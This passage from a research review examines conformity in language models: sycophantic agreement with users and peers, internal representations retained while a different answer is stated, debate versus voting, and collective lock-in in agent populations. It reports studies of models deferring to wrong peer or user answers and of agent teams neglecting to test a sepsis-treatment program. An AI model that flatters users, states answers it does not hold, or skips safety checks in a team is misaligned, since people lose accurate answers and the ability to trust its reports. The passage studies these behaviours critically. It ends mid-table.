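| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When their earlier answers were in the context, three of the models clearly retained the middle term while stating the peers' answer, and Llama barely did. The logit lens gave scores of at most 0.06 for the same cases, although it also ranked the middle term above the control, usually outside the top 100. The J-lens scores also depend on the cutoff. Counting only the top 10 tokens reduces Qwen3.5-4B's score to 0.12 and the others to zero, so the middle term was present but seldom ranked near the top.

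The Sagrada Familia example is easy to follow but not typical. Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, and Qwen3.6-27B did so only 14 times. Most cases come from questions such as "Which country was this person born in?", where the middle term is the city of birth.

All four models retained the middle term even when the earlier answer was hidden, so a model doesn't represent Spain only because it can still see "Madrid" in the prompt. It can work out the middle term from the question while stating someone else's answer. But the visible answer did contribute to Qwen3.5-4B's high score. On questions where this model gave in whether or not the answer was visible, hiding it lowered the score by 0.44.

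Hiding the answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Kumaran and colleagues saw a similar effect in Gemma 3 12B, which resisted advice much more when it could see its earlier answer. Llama gave in less often when the answer was hidden. This may be partly because its prompts had a different format, with the peers' statements inside the user's messages.

### What made the models give in

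Ni and Zou also varied which step the peers got wrong. In one version, the peers stated the correct middle term and then drew the wrong conclusion, as if they had said that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain and that the capital of Spain is Rome. Llama gave in 8% of the time, compared with 90% when the same number of peers stated only the wrong answer. Qwen3.6-27B's rate fell from 39% to 6% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 8% to zero, while Gemma's hardly changed.

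The peers were equally unanimous in both versions, so pressure from a united group cannot explain the difference. The models most likely detected a conflict with something they had learned, which suggests informational influence. However, the second version also included the correct middle term in the prompt, which could have helped the models in other ways.

When the peers instead stated a wrong middle term, for example by saying that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy, the models gave in about as often as they did to the bare answer, or more often. Gemma's rate doubled to 52%.

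### A retained premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou state that a represented premise does not show what a model believes, although the title *Silent Dissent* suggests private disagreement. A person who defers to three experts may remember their own calculation and still think the experts are more likely to be right. Retaining the premise is therefore compatible with both informational and normative influence, and the experiment did not vary who would see the answer or the consequences of disagreeing.

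A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator required every agent to state a particular wrong answer, the models almost always obeyed. The middle term then scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three, although nothing had persuaded any of the models. A model that only has to repeat an answer may not need to work out its own, so Llama's 0.03 does not show that it had abandoned its premise. In Llama and Qwen3.6-27B, a peer's passing mention of a different middle term also lowered the score about as much as giving in did, even though the models kept their answers.

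Ni and Zou then tested whether the retained premise could still affect the answer. In cases where a model had given in, they added the J-lens pattern for the original middle term to its activations. At the most effective strength, Qwen3.5-4B's most likely next token became the start of its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% with the pattern for an unrelated middle term. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%. The injection had no effect on Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the strength after seeing the results, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

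The researchers write that the Qwen models look like cases of public compliance without private acceptance. But the injection only shows that the models could still produce "Madrid" when the researchers strengthened "Spain" in their activations. A model that had really been persuaded by its peers would presumably do the same, since it would still know the capital of Spain.

If models suppress better answers than the ones they state, counting the suppressed answers should improve a group's decisions. Ni and Zou tested this by having three copies of each model debate freely and using the J-lens to infer a vote for each copy. In the first round after the copies saw each other's answers, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate as the most common inferred answer for all four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, the stated answer was correct 76% of the time and the inferred answer 71%.

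### Where the peers' answer takes hold

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tried to locate the point at which peers change a model's answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 MMLU humanities questions on which it assigned the correct answer a probability above 80%. They then added arguments from three named models for one wrong answer, and a closing line saying that all three agreed. They counted the model as yielding if its activations at layer 25 were closer to those typical of the wrong answer than to those typical of the correct one. By this measure, it yielded on 75.8% of the questions.

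To find where this happens, Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching. They recorded the model's activations on the question alone, copied them at one layer into the run with peers, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability this restored. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. Patching at layer 14 restored about 38% of the loss, at layer 16 about 87%, and from layer 18 onward about 97%. The results for Mistral-7B were similar. They conclude that the peers' influence takes effect in layers 14 to 18, mainly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

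Those layers may be where the model settles on any answer. In prompts without peers, a simple classifier identified the correct letter from the activations about 41% of the time at layer 14 and 80% at layer 19. Patching at earlier layers fails if later layers can still get information from the peers' text, and patching at later ones works if the copied activations already contain the answer. The same result would therefore appear if peers' answers affected the output through the ordinary process of answering, without a mechanism specific to conformity.

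Kumarappan and Mujoo also think that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning instead of activating a circuit for sycophancy. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to find the 100 features that the peers' arguments had changed most. Resetting these to their usual values lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points. Nearly all of this drop came from features that the arguments had weakened, which is why they infer suppression. But the correct answer gained only 3.5 points and the rest went to other wrong answers, so the reset removed the peers' influence without restoring much of the reasoning.

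Changing the prompt gives clearer evidence of what the model was responding to. Three anonymous arguments without a closing line made it yield on 35.8% of questions. Adding "The correct answer is" and the wrong letter raised this to 69.8%, and adding that three out of three sources gave that answer raised it to 82.3%. The plain statement of the answer accounted for most of the increase. Without any arguments or peers, that statement still made the model yield on 64% of questions, which agrees with Hu and Qu's results for text without a source. Claiming that 100 out of 100 sources agreed was less effective than claiming three out of three, perhaps because the prompt contained only three.

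The model also yielded more often when the named models' arguments appeared as its own earlier replies or as the output of a software tool (about 98% of questions) than when they appeared in the user's message (75.8%). Like the effect of Hu and Qu's retrieved reference, this difference looks more like trust in a source than a response to social pressure.

### Pressure from a user

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied seven models of about 7 billion parameters each under pressure from a single user. When the user wrote "I believe the right answer is" followed by a wrong option, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed that the user's answer began to score higher than the correct one at around layer 19.

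In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt contained the user's opinion. The opinion seems to have prevented that answer from forming instead of replacing it afterwards, which differs slightly from their description of the effect as an override of learned knowledge in late layers. Together with *Silent Dissent*, this raises the possibility that a model can complete the first step of its own reasoning without ever reaching its own answer. However, the two experiments used different questions, and nobody has tested this directly.

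Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with and without the user's opinion, and swapping in either direction changed how often Llama agreed. But they made the swaps at layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is almost complete, so the result doesn't show where the user's influence began.

Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast this late shift with the earlier one they found under peer pressure, but the two are closer than the contrast suggests. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the preferences in Wang and colleagues' test began to separate around layers 16 to 19, which overlaps with layers 14 to 18. When Kumarappan and Mujoo had a user assert a wrong answer to questions involving calculation, patching within the same layers as for peers recovered most of the loss. Peers and users may therefore influence the model through much the same process.

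The user's claimed expertise made little difference, with agreement rates for beginners and experts differing by at most 4.4 percentage points in any of Wang and colleagues' models. Grammatical person mattered more. On average, the models agreed 13.6 points more often with a user who said "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the belief to a third person of the same expertise. Weighing evidence would favour the expert over the beginner, so the models were not doing this well. Their greater agreement with the first person could be deference to the user, although a reported opinion is second-hand and might reasonably count for less.

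### Looking for two kinds of conformity

Bito and colleagues tried to distinguish normative from informational influence in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. Using the prompts from their fruit vote, they recorded the residual stream just before the model replied under a named ballot and a secret one, and subtracted one from the other. They did the same with prompts in which the model's colleagues had seen the room and prompts in which they had not. The first difference was meant to capture normative influence and the second informational influence.

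Bito and colleagues compared the two differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was negative up to about layer 25 of 80 and rose steeply in the last five layers. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have distinct internal mechanisms, but they describe the analysis as ongoing.

The prompts contained different sentences, which weakens the comparison. One pair was about names and ballots, the other about wall colour and lighting. A model has to represent these sentences differently to process them, so the vectors could differ even if it had only one mechanism for conformity, or none. The sentences also appeared in different parts of the prompt. The vectors were probably similar in the last layers because every reply had to begin with the same punctuation, and those layers were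 preparing that instead of the vote.

A better test would use many differently worded cues for each kind of influence. If the model distinguishes between the two kinds, the vector for a named ballot should be more similar to the vector for a performance review than to the vector for well-informed colleagues. Researchers could then add the publicity vector to activations on an unrelated question and see whether the model moves toward its peers' answer there too.

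*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement with users on factual questions and on matters of opinion. It found that Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two kinds of agreement in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does, so studying one model would not be enough to settle whether language models represent them separately.

The evidence for people is better because *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, 2022) separated the two influences within one task. Subjects moved further toward a partner's estimate when they were unsure of their own, which is informational influence. They also moved further when the partner had just deferred to them, which is normative influence, but only if they thought the partner was human. In brain scans, activity in the dorsal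 anterior cingulate cortex tracked both influences with human partners but only the informational one with computers. A network of other regions tracked the normative influence.

### Whether training on human feedback is the cause

A common explanation for conformity in language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this method, people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce replies that the second predicts people will prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

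Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this explanation by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their Instruct versions. They used four model families and three ways of presenting the peers. On questions that both versions could answer, the base model yielded at least as often as the Instruct model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Conformity can therefore arise without RLHF, and Zhu and colleagues had also found more of it in base models.

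This does not show that later training always reduces conformity. The next table gives the rates for two of the three presentations. Each version was tested on the questions it could answer confidently, so the base and Instruct rates cover somewhat different questions.

| Family | Named peers, base | Named peers, Instruct | As own earlier replies, base | As own earlier replies, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
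| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

The condition with named peers is the closest of these to an ordinary multi-agent prompt. In it, the Instruct version of Gemma yielded far less than its base model, while the Instruct version of Mistral yielded far more than its own. Llama and Qwen yielded about as much in both versions. The opposite effects in Gemma and Mistral offset each other in the average.

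The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because developers first train Instruct models to imitate example replies. That stage could reduce conformity while RLHF increases it, or the reverse. Base models may also yield for a different reason, by copying the option that the prompt repeatedly named before ending with "The correct answer is" and an open bracket. The training data for recent base models probably also includes many chatbot conversations, so they could have learned agreeable habits from models that did go through RLHF.

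Two of the models Wang and colleagues tested, OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B, are older and had no training on human feedback, yet they also agreed with users' wrong opinions. But both models are weak and might have answered few of the questions correctly even without those opinions.

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how human feedback can strengthen a tendency to agree. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, across the base model's possible replies, between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward. In the simplest case, where a reply either endorses the belief or doesn't, and the base model endorses it with probability p, this covariance is:

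p × (1 − p) × (average reward when endorsing − average reward when not endorsing)

A small amount of training makes the model endorse a belief more often if replies that endorse it get higher reward on average than those that don't, and less often if they get lower reward. The effect is largest when the base model is undecided, and it vanishes when the base model never endorses the belief, because there are no endorsing replies to reinforce.

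This result is about users, not peers, but it is compatible with Kumarappan and Mujoo's. A base model can already tend to conform, and RLHF then strengthens or weakens that tendency, depending on which replies people preferred. Rewarding a model for agreeing with users might also make it agree with peers, especially when their statements appear inside the user's message. To measure the effect of RLHF alone, researchers would have to test the same model immediately before and after that stage, with the same peers and questions. This comparison is feasible because some developers of open models publish these intermediate versions.

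## What conformity does to group decisions

A vote among several agents is useful because the agents make different mistakes. Agents that follow one another tend to make the same mistakes, so conformity can make the group's decisions worse even when each agent is as accurate as before.

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 60% of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the other four copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because it is right only when the first agent is. Testing the agents one by one would not detect this loss, because each is still right 60% of the time. If only one agent copies the first, the majority is right 65% of the time. If two do, the first agent determines three of the five votes, so the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as when all four copy.

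Copying also makes agreement less informative. Five agents agree on the wrong answer 1% of the time when they answer independently, but 40% of the time when the others copy the first.

The effect of conformity also depends on when it happens. If all five agents answer independently and then adopt the majority's answer, each agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 68% without making the vote less accurate. But voting can reduce accuracy on questions that agents usually get wrong. Five independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, so copying one agent would be more accurate.

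### Debate as a count of answers

Agents in a debate hear from several peers, so they don't simply copy the first speaker. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) modelled debate to find out whether it should make agents more accurate.

In their model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. Suppose the correct answer has a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so the agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If four of five agents then give the correct answer, the weights become 7 and 3, and that chance rises to 70%. If only two do, the weights become 5 and 5, and the chance falls to 50%.

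These changes cancel out on average. Let p be the agent's belief in the correct answer, S its total weight, and n the number of agents it hears. If those agents are also right with average probability p, it should expect np correct answers, and its expected new belief is:

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The agents' beliefs form a martingale over any number of rounds if the agents are identical and all hear one another. This can fail when agents hear only their neighbours in a line or a ring, because their beliefs then diverge. When agents differ but all hear one another, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent starts with the same total weight.

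Choi and colleagues conclude that the vote accounts for essentially all of the benefit of a debate. Their theorem concerns the average agent, however, and under the same model, debate makes the vote slightly less accurate. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, a vote on the five agents' first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time, because all five agents have updated on the same sample of answers and a misleading sample affects them all.

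### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense reasoning, and judgments of which reply is more helpful and harmless. Each group had five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average accuracy for the version of debate in which every agent sees all the others' answers and reasoning. The debating groups also voted at the end.

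| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, voting on the first answers was the best method for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. But Qwen's average depends heavily on 100 arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Without the arithmetic and school mathematics questions, two rounds of debate beat voting by about 1.3 percentage points. Three GPT-4 agents were about as accurate with either method on four benchmarks.

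As the theory predicts, the average agent's accuracy changed little between rounds on most benchmarks. But these figures start at round 1, when Qwen's agents were right on 54% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 81% for agents answering alone. The counting model can't explain such a drop. One possible cause is that some revised answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Choi and colleagues found that this problem can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On the school mathematics questions, debate scored 75% and voting 67% under an earlier scoring method, but when agents had to state their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

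### When a message carries more than a vote

The theorem assumes that messages act only as counts, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess each add one to the weight of an answer. Debate among identical agents can therefore improve their average accuracy only if correct answers come with something else that agents respond to, such as better reasons.

If every correct answer in the example adds two to the weight instead of one, the average agent's expected accuracy rises from 60% to 68% after one round. If wrong answers get the double weight instead, because the arguments for them are more persuasive, expected accuracy falls to 51%.

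Several papers have changed the model in this way. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds a confidence score to each message and proves that the expected belief in the correct answer then rises if confidence is positively correlated with being correct. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent privately critiques the debate, and belief in the correct answer rises if training makes these critiques favour the truth. An earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues gives conditions under which debate can beat a majority vote, including that at least one agent's first response fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theorem alongside Choi and colleagues' result. The two theorems are compatible because a response in Hu and colleagues' model can carry more information than a single vote.

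Real models seem to vary in whether they meet these conditions. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate had little advantage over voting for Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting advantage for Qwen3-4B. It attributes successful debates to correct minority proposals that the group can verify. In Hao and colleagues' debates between copies of GPT-4o, reading peers' reasons improved the majority vote no more than reconsidering without them did.

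### Debates that made groups worse

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups mixed models, and others used copies of one model. Each group voted on its answers before debating and again after two rounds. The researchers used 100 questions from each of three datasets and repeated the test five times.

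| Dataset | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Average change in the vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0 | 10 | −3.4 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3 | 7 | −3.4 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6 | 4 | +0.3 points |

The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on MMLU in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than a percentage point on every dataset. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

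If agents only counted their peers' answers, the vote's accuracy could fall a little, but among identical agents individual accuracy should stay the same on average. Wynn and colleagues found more changes from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct, so wrong answers seem to have had more influence than counting alone would give them. But they had no condition in which agents reconsidered without peers, and some of the changes would probably have happened anyway.

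Mathematics may have gone better because another agent can check the steps of a solution, while a common-sense answer often rests on a judgment. That can't be the whole explanation, because three copies of Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.4 points on the mathematics questions, and voting also beat debate on such questions in Choi and colleagues' tests. In those cases, the agents may not have checked the steps well enough to benefit.

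Agents were most likely to drop a correct answer when neither of the other two agents shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence, but an agent that treats the others' answers as evidence would behave the same way. They also tried a prompt that promised a payoff for correct answers and told agents to maximise it. If agents were giving up answers they thought correct just to agree with the others, the prompt should have reduced harmful revisions. It did not reduce them significantly, and in many cases they became more common. This is some evidence that agents were not revising just to agree, though an imaginary payoff may be too weak an incentive to change much.

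A more recent experiment separates the effect of peers from that of extra thinking. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B debate, and compared them with agents that reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. Debate improved on the initial vote by about one percentage point in two of the models and by less in the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone. In twelve-round debates, the three agents together provided little more than one independent vote. Shared errors may also be hard to notice in a transcript, since Huang and colleagues' agents often adopted false answers in private without endorsing them in the chat.

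The peers' reasoning influenced these agents more than their bare answers did, so the agents were not just counting how many peers gave each answer. But they may not have examined the reasoning very closely. When the researchers interrupted Qwen agents that were about to change their answer, before the agents had written any reasoning of their own, 65% already gave the new answer, compared with 22% of agents that changed their answer without seeing peers. Much of the reasoning that agents wrote after reading their peers therefore seems to have elaborated on a choice they had already made.

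### Debates that changed almost nothing

Debates can also fail without conformity. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), the agents argued but hardly ever changed their minds. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 Terra, while others combined three GPT-5.6 models, or combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines.

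The tone requested in the prompt strongly affected how much agreement the agents expressed, but their own positions barely changed. Depending on the group, they strongly agreed with their peer in 71–96% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 10–19% when told to test the peer's position. In debates between two agents, they chose a different survey option in only 4–5% of turns. Across all the groups, 92–97% of final choices matched the initial ones.

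The agents often agreed from the start, which partly explains this stability. When they had no instruction about tone, 65–92% of replies expressed strong agreement. Qian therefore also ran debates in which one agent was secretly told to oppose the other. The opposed agents changed their choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the same debates continued without that instruction.

The agents could also see their own earlier answers, and seeing its earlier answers made Kumaran and colleagues' Gemma model much harder to sway. Qian's data suggest a similar effect. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option an average probability of 46% before it could see its own answer and 93% once the answer was in the prompt. An agent this committed gives little weight to each new message, so its peers' answers hardly affect its own.

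When agents did switch, they had usually just agreed strongly with a peer's objection. In one case, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian suggests that such contributions are rare when all agents have the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools. The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether more switching would have improved the groups' decisions. It does show that heated disagreement in a transcript doesn't prove that the agents are reconsidering their positions.

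### How group size decides a convention

Even a slight tendency in each agent can determine what a population of hundreds or thousands does. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five encounters but never sees the population as a whole.

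To simulate large populations, the researchers extracted the probability that a model would choose each word given each possible memory. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B with eleven pairs of words, most of them socially sensitive.

GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but populations of three agents settled on "African" in 60% of the runs that reached consensus. That share rose to 72% with ten agents, 98% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. In other cases, interaction strengthened an existing preference or reversed it. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

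The cause is how agents respond to their memories. A model with no initial preference may still take up one word more readily than the other after hearing it, so that word needs a smaller share of early choices to win. Suppose, as a simplification, that a word wins whenever it makes up more than 45% of first choices, and that each agent picks it half the time. It would win 62% of the time with ten agents, 82% with a hundred and 99.9% with a thousand, because the share varies less around 50% in larger populations and so is less likely to fall to 45% or below.

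Flint and colleagues confirmed this with equations for an infinitely large population. For many pairs of words, agreement on either word would be stable, but the starting point led to only one of them. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A test on a small group could therefore give the wrong idea of what a large one will do.

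Agents in this game could conform without seeking approval, because matching earned points and earlier partners' words were evidence of what the next partner would say. But each population consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other, so mixed populations or structured networks could behave differently.

### Populations that get stuck

A population can also keep an opinion that its members would not choose if the group were evenly divided. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 copies of a model, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw the others' opinions, but no reasons for them and not its own earlier opinion, and then stated which of the two it supported. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration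 policy to cats and dogs.

For almost all models and pairs, one formula described the probability P that an agent chose opinion A:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, h is the model's own lean toward A, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. In log-odds, the formula is 2β(m + h), so it has the same form as the rule for adding up independent answers.

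A population can settle on the option its agents lean against if β is above 1 and the model's own lean is weak enough. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 8% of the time when 90% of the group supports B. A population that starts with most agents supporting B then settles at about 94% support for B, although every agent leans toward A.

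A group can get stuck even if its members treat each peer's opinion as only weak evidence. With 50 agents, β = 1 corresponds to treating each peer as right about 51% of the time. The members' mistake would be to count every opinion as independent when most of them came from following the others.

De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In simulations that started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, whether the group stayed there or recovered mostly matched the formula's prediction. Larger models tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

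The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion, then later removed them. With Gemma 3 27B, 35 such agents moved a population of 50 from supporting gender self-identification to supporting classification by biological sex, and the population kept that position after the agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In some cases, adding agents equal to less than 10% of the population was enough to change its position.

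De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes collective misalignment, meaning that a population supports the opposite of what its model leans toward. On contested political questions, this need not conflict with human values. The agents had no information except their peers' opinions, so only the count of those opinions and their own lean could influence them. The experiment therefore can't show whether arguments would change the outcome in a population stuck on the position its model leans against.

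When De Marzo and colleagues varied the population from 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly. The models were therefore responding mainly to the percentage of agents on each side. If they had treated every agent as an independent source, a 60–40 split among 500 would have moved them far more than the same split among 20. The models still got stuck, even though they gave larger groups less weight than independent opinions would deserve.

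### Failures that don't come from agreement

Teams can make worse decisions than single agents even when no one has a peer's opinion to follow. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent to a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for a part of the program.

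The team's programs detected a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. The programmers could not message one another, so they had no shared verdict to conform to.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they found it. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. A group chat, which gives agents more opportunity to conform, narrowed the gap for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The most reliable remedy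 was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

The statistical adjustment can't prove that these behaviours caused the gap. The model that labelled them also had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its labels. On a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap less well, and Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than a single agent. Still, advice to resist peer pressure would not help much if no one on the team tests the finished product.

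### What groups gain from conformity

Sometimes agreement is valuable in itself. In the naming game, two agents that choose words at random match half the time and gain an average of 25 points per encounter. Once the population shares a word, they gain 100. Nearly all of Flint and colleagues' populations reached such a convention without central direction. Software agents that must use the same file format or variable names have a similar reason to follow one another, even if another choice would be slightly better.

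Conformity can also correct individual errors, especially if agents yield most where they are least reliable. The models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* did this to some extent, as each tended to conform more on the tasks that the other models found hardest, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Yielding never helped in that test because the peers were always wrong, but with competent peers it would often help.

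A capable agent can also improve a group when weaker agents outnumber it. When Wynn and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent with two Llama agents, debate raised the accuracy of the group's vote on school mathematics from 88.4% to 92.8%. That is close to the 93.2% GPT-4o-mini scored alone, so the weaker agents were probably adopting its answers.

Choi and colleagues improved debate by making agents more conformist. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, these rules raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 75% and 76%, because the majority was right more often than the average agent. Voting on the group's first answers would have done slightly better, at 77%.

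## Getting agents to weigh reasons instead of numbers

Conformity corrects some answers and spoils others, so a remedy that only makes agents more stubborn may gain nothing. Let p be the share of answers that are correct before agents hear their peers, h the share of those correct answers that they then give up, and b the share of wrong answers that they then correct:

accuracy after hearing peers = p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × b

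A good remedy lowers h, the rate of harmful revisions, while mostly preserving b, the rate of beneficial ones. A prompt that lowers both by ten points raises accuracy by six points if 80% of the agents' initial answers are correct, but lowers it by six if only 20% are. A test that uses only questions the model first got right cannot detect the drop in beneficial revisions, because it includes no wrong answers to correct.

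### An instruction to think independently

Hao and colleagues tested such a prompt on GPT-4o, in debates where each agent saw the answers of four other copies but not their reasons. They instructed the agent to re-evaluate the question independently, and to change its answer only if it could find a concrete reason why its current answer was wrong and another was better. The prompt left the peers' answers in view and only reduced the weight the agent was meant to give them.

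For the first test of the prompt, they used the answer key to select 1,466 cases in which an agent had begun with the correct answer and kept it when it reconsidered without peers. A statistical model then ranked these cases by how likely the agent was to give up its answer for a peer's wrong one. In the highest-risk fifth, the prompt lowered harmful adoption from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. It made no clear difference in the lowest-risk fifth or in a random fifth. Because every agent started out correct, a rule against changing answers would have scored 100%.

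Outside an experiment, the correct answers are unknown, so Hao and colleagues also ranked all 5,200 cases by the predicted chance that the agent would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available before the agent reconsidered. They applied the prompt to the top fifth. Harmful revisions fell by about 15, but corrections fell by about 22 and switches between wrong answers by about 57. Accuracy in this group changed by −0.8 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to 2.0), so the prompt had no detectable benefit.

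### Why the value of a change is hard to predict

Given one agent that adopted a peer's answer and one that didn't, the model ranked the adopter higher 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Hao and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to predict only harmful adoptions, this figure fell to 66%.

Most of the nine predictors measure how outnumbered an agent is, for example by counting the peers that share its answer or the peers that agree on one alternative. Outnumbered agents in these debates tended to change their answers whether they were right or wrong. The vote count therefore predicts whether an agent will change its answer much better than it predicts whether the change will help. Predicting whether the change will help requires knowing which answer is correct, and that is what the agents were trying to work out.

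GPT-4o's confidence did not fill this gap. The model reported an average confidence of 99% in its correct answers and 97% in its wrong ones. The probabilities it assigned to its answers differed only slightly more, at 92% and 87%, and overlapped heavily. Among the 1,466 cases that began with a correct answer, a ranking based on the peers' votes placed agents that would give in above the others 79% of the time. A ranking based on confidence and the other predictors did so 48% of the time, no better than chance. Predicting harm was easy in this group only because the answer key had already identified the starting answers as correct, so any change would be harmful.

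### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed the labels that identify an agent's own answer instead of adding an instruction. A standard debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own recent opinion and the others as those of other agents. Choi and colleagues labelled every answer "Agent Opinion" with a number, put the answers in random order and kept the reasoning. The agent's earlier answer therefore stays in the prompt without its label, unlike when the answer is hidden, which made several models easier to sway.

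They tested groups of five copies of a model, in which each agent read one peer's response. The table shows what agents did when they disagreed with that peer on questions from a medical exam.

| Model | Labelled: took peer's answer | Labelled: kept own | Anonymous: took peer's answer | Anonymous: kept own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
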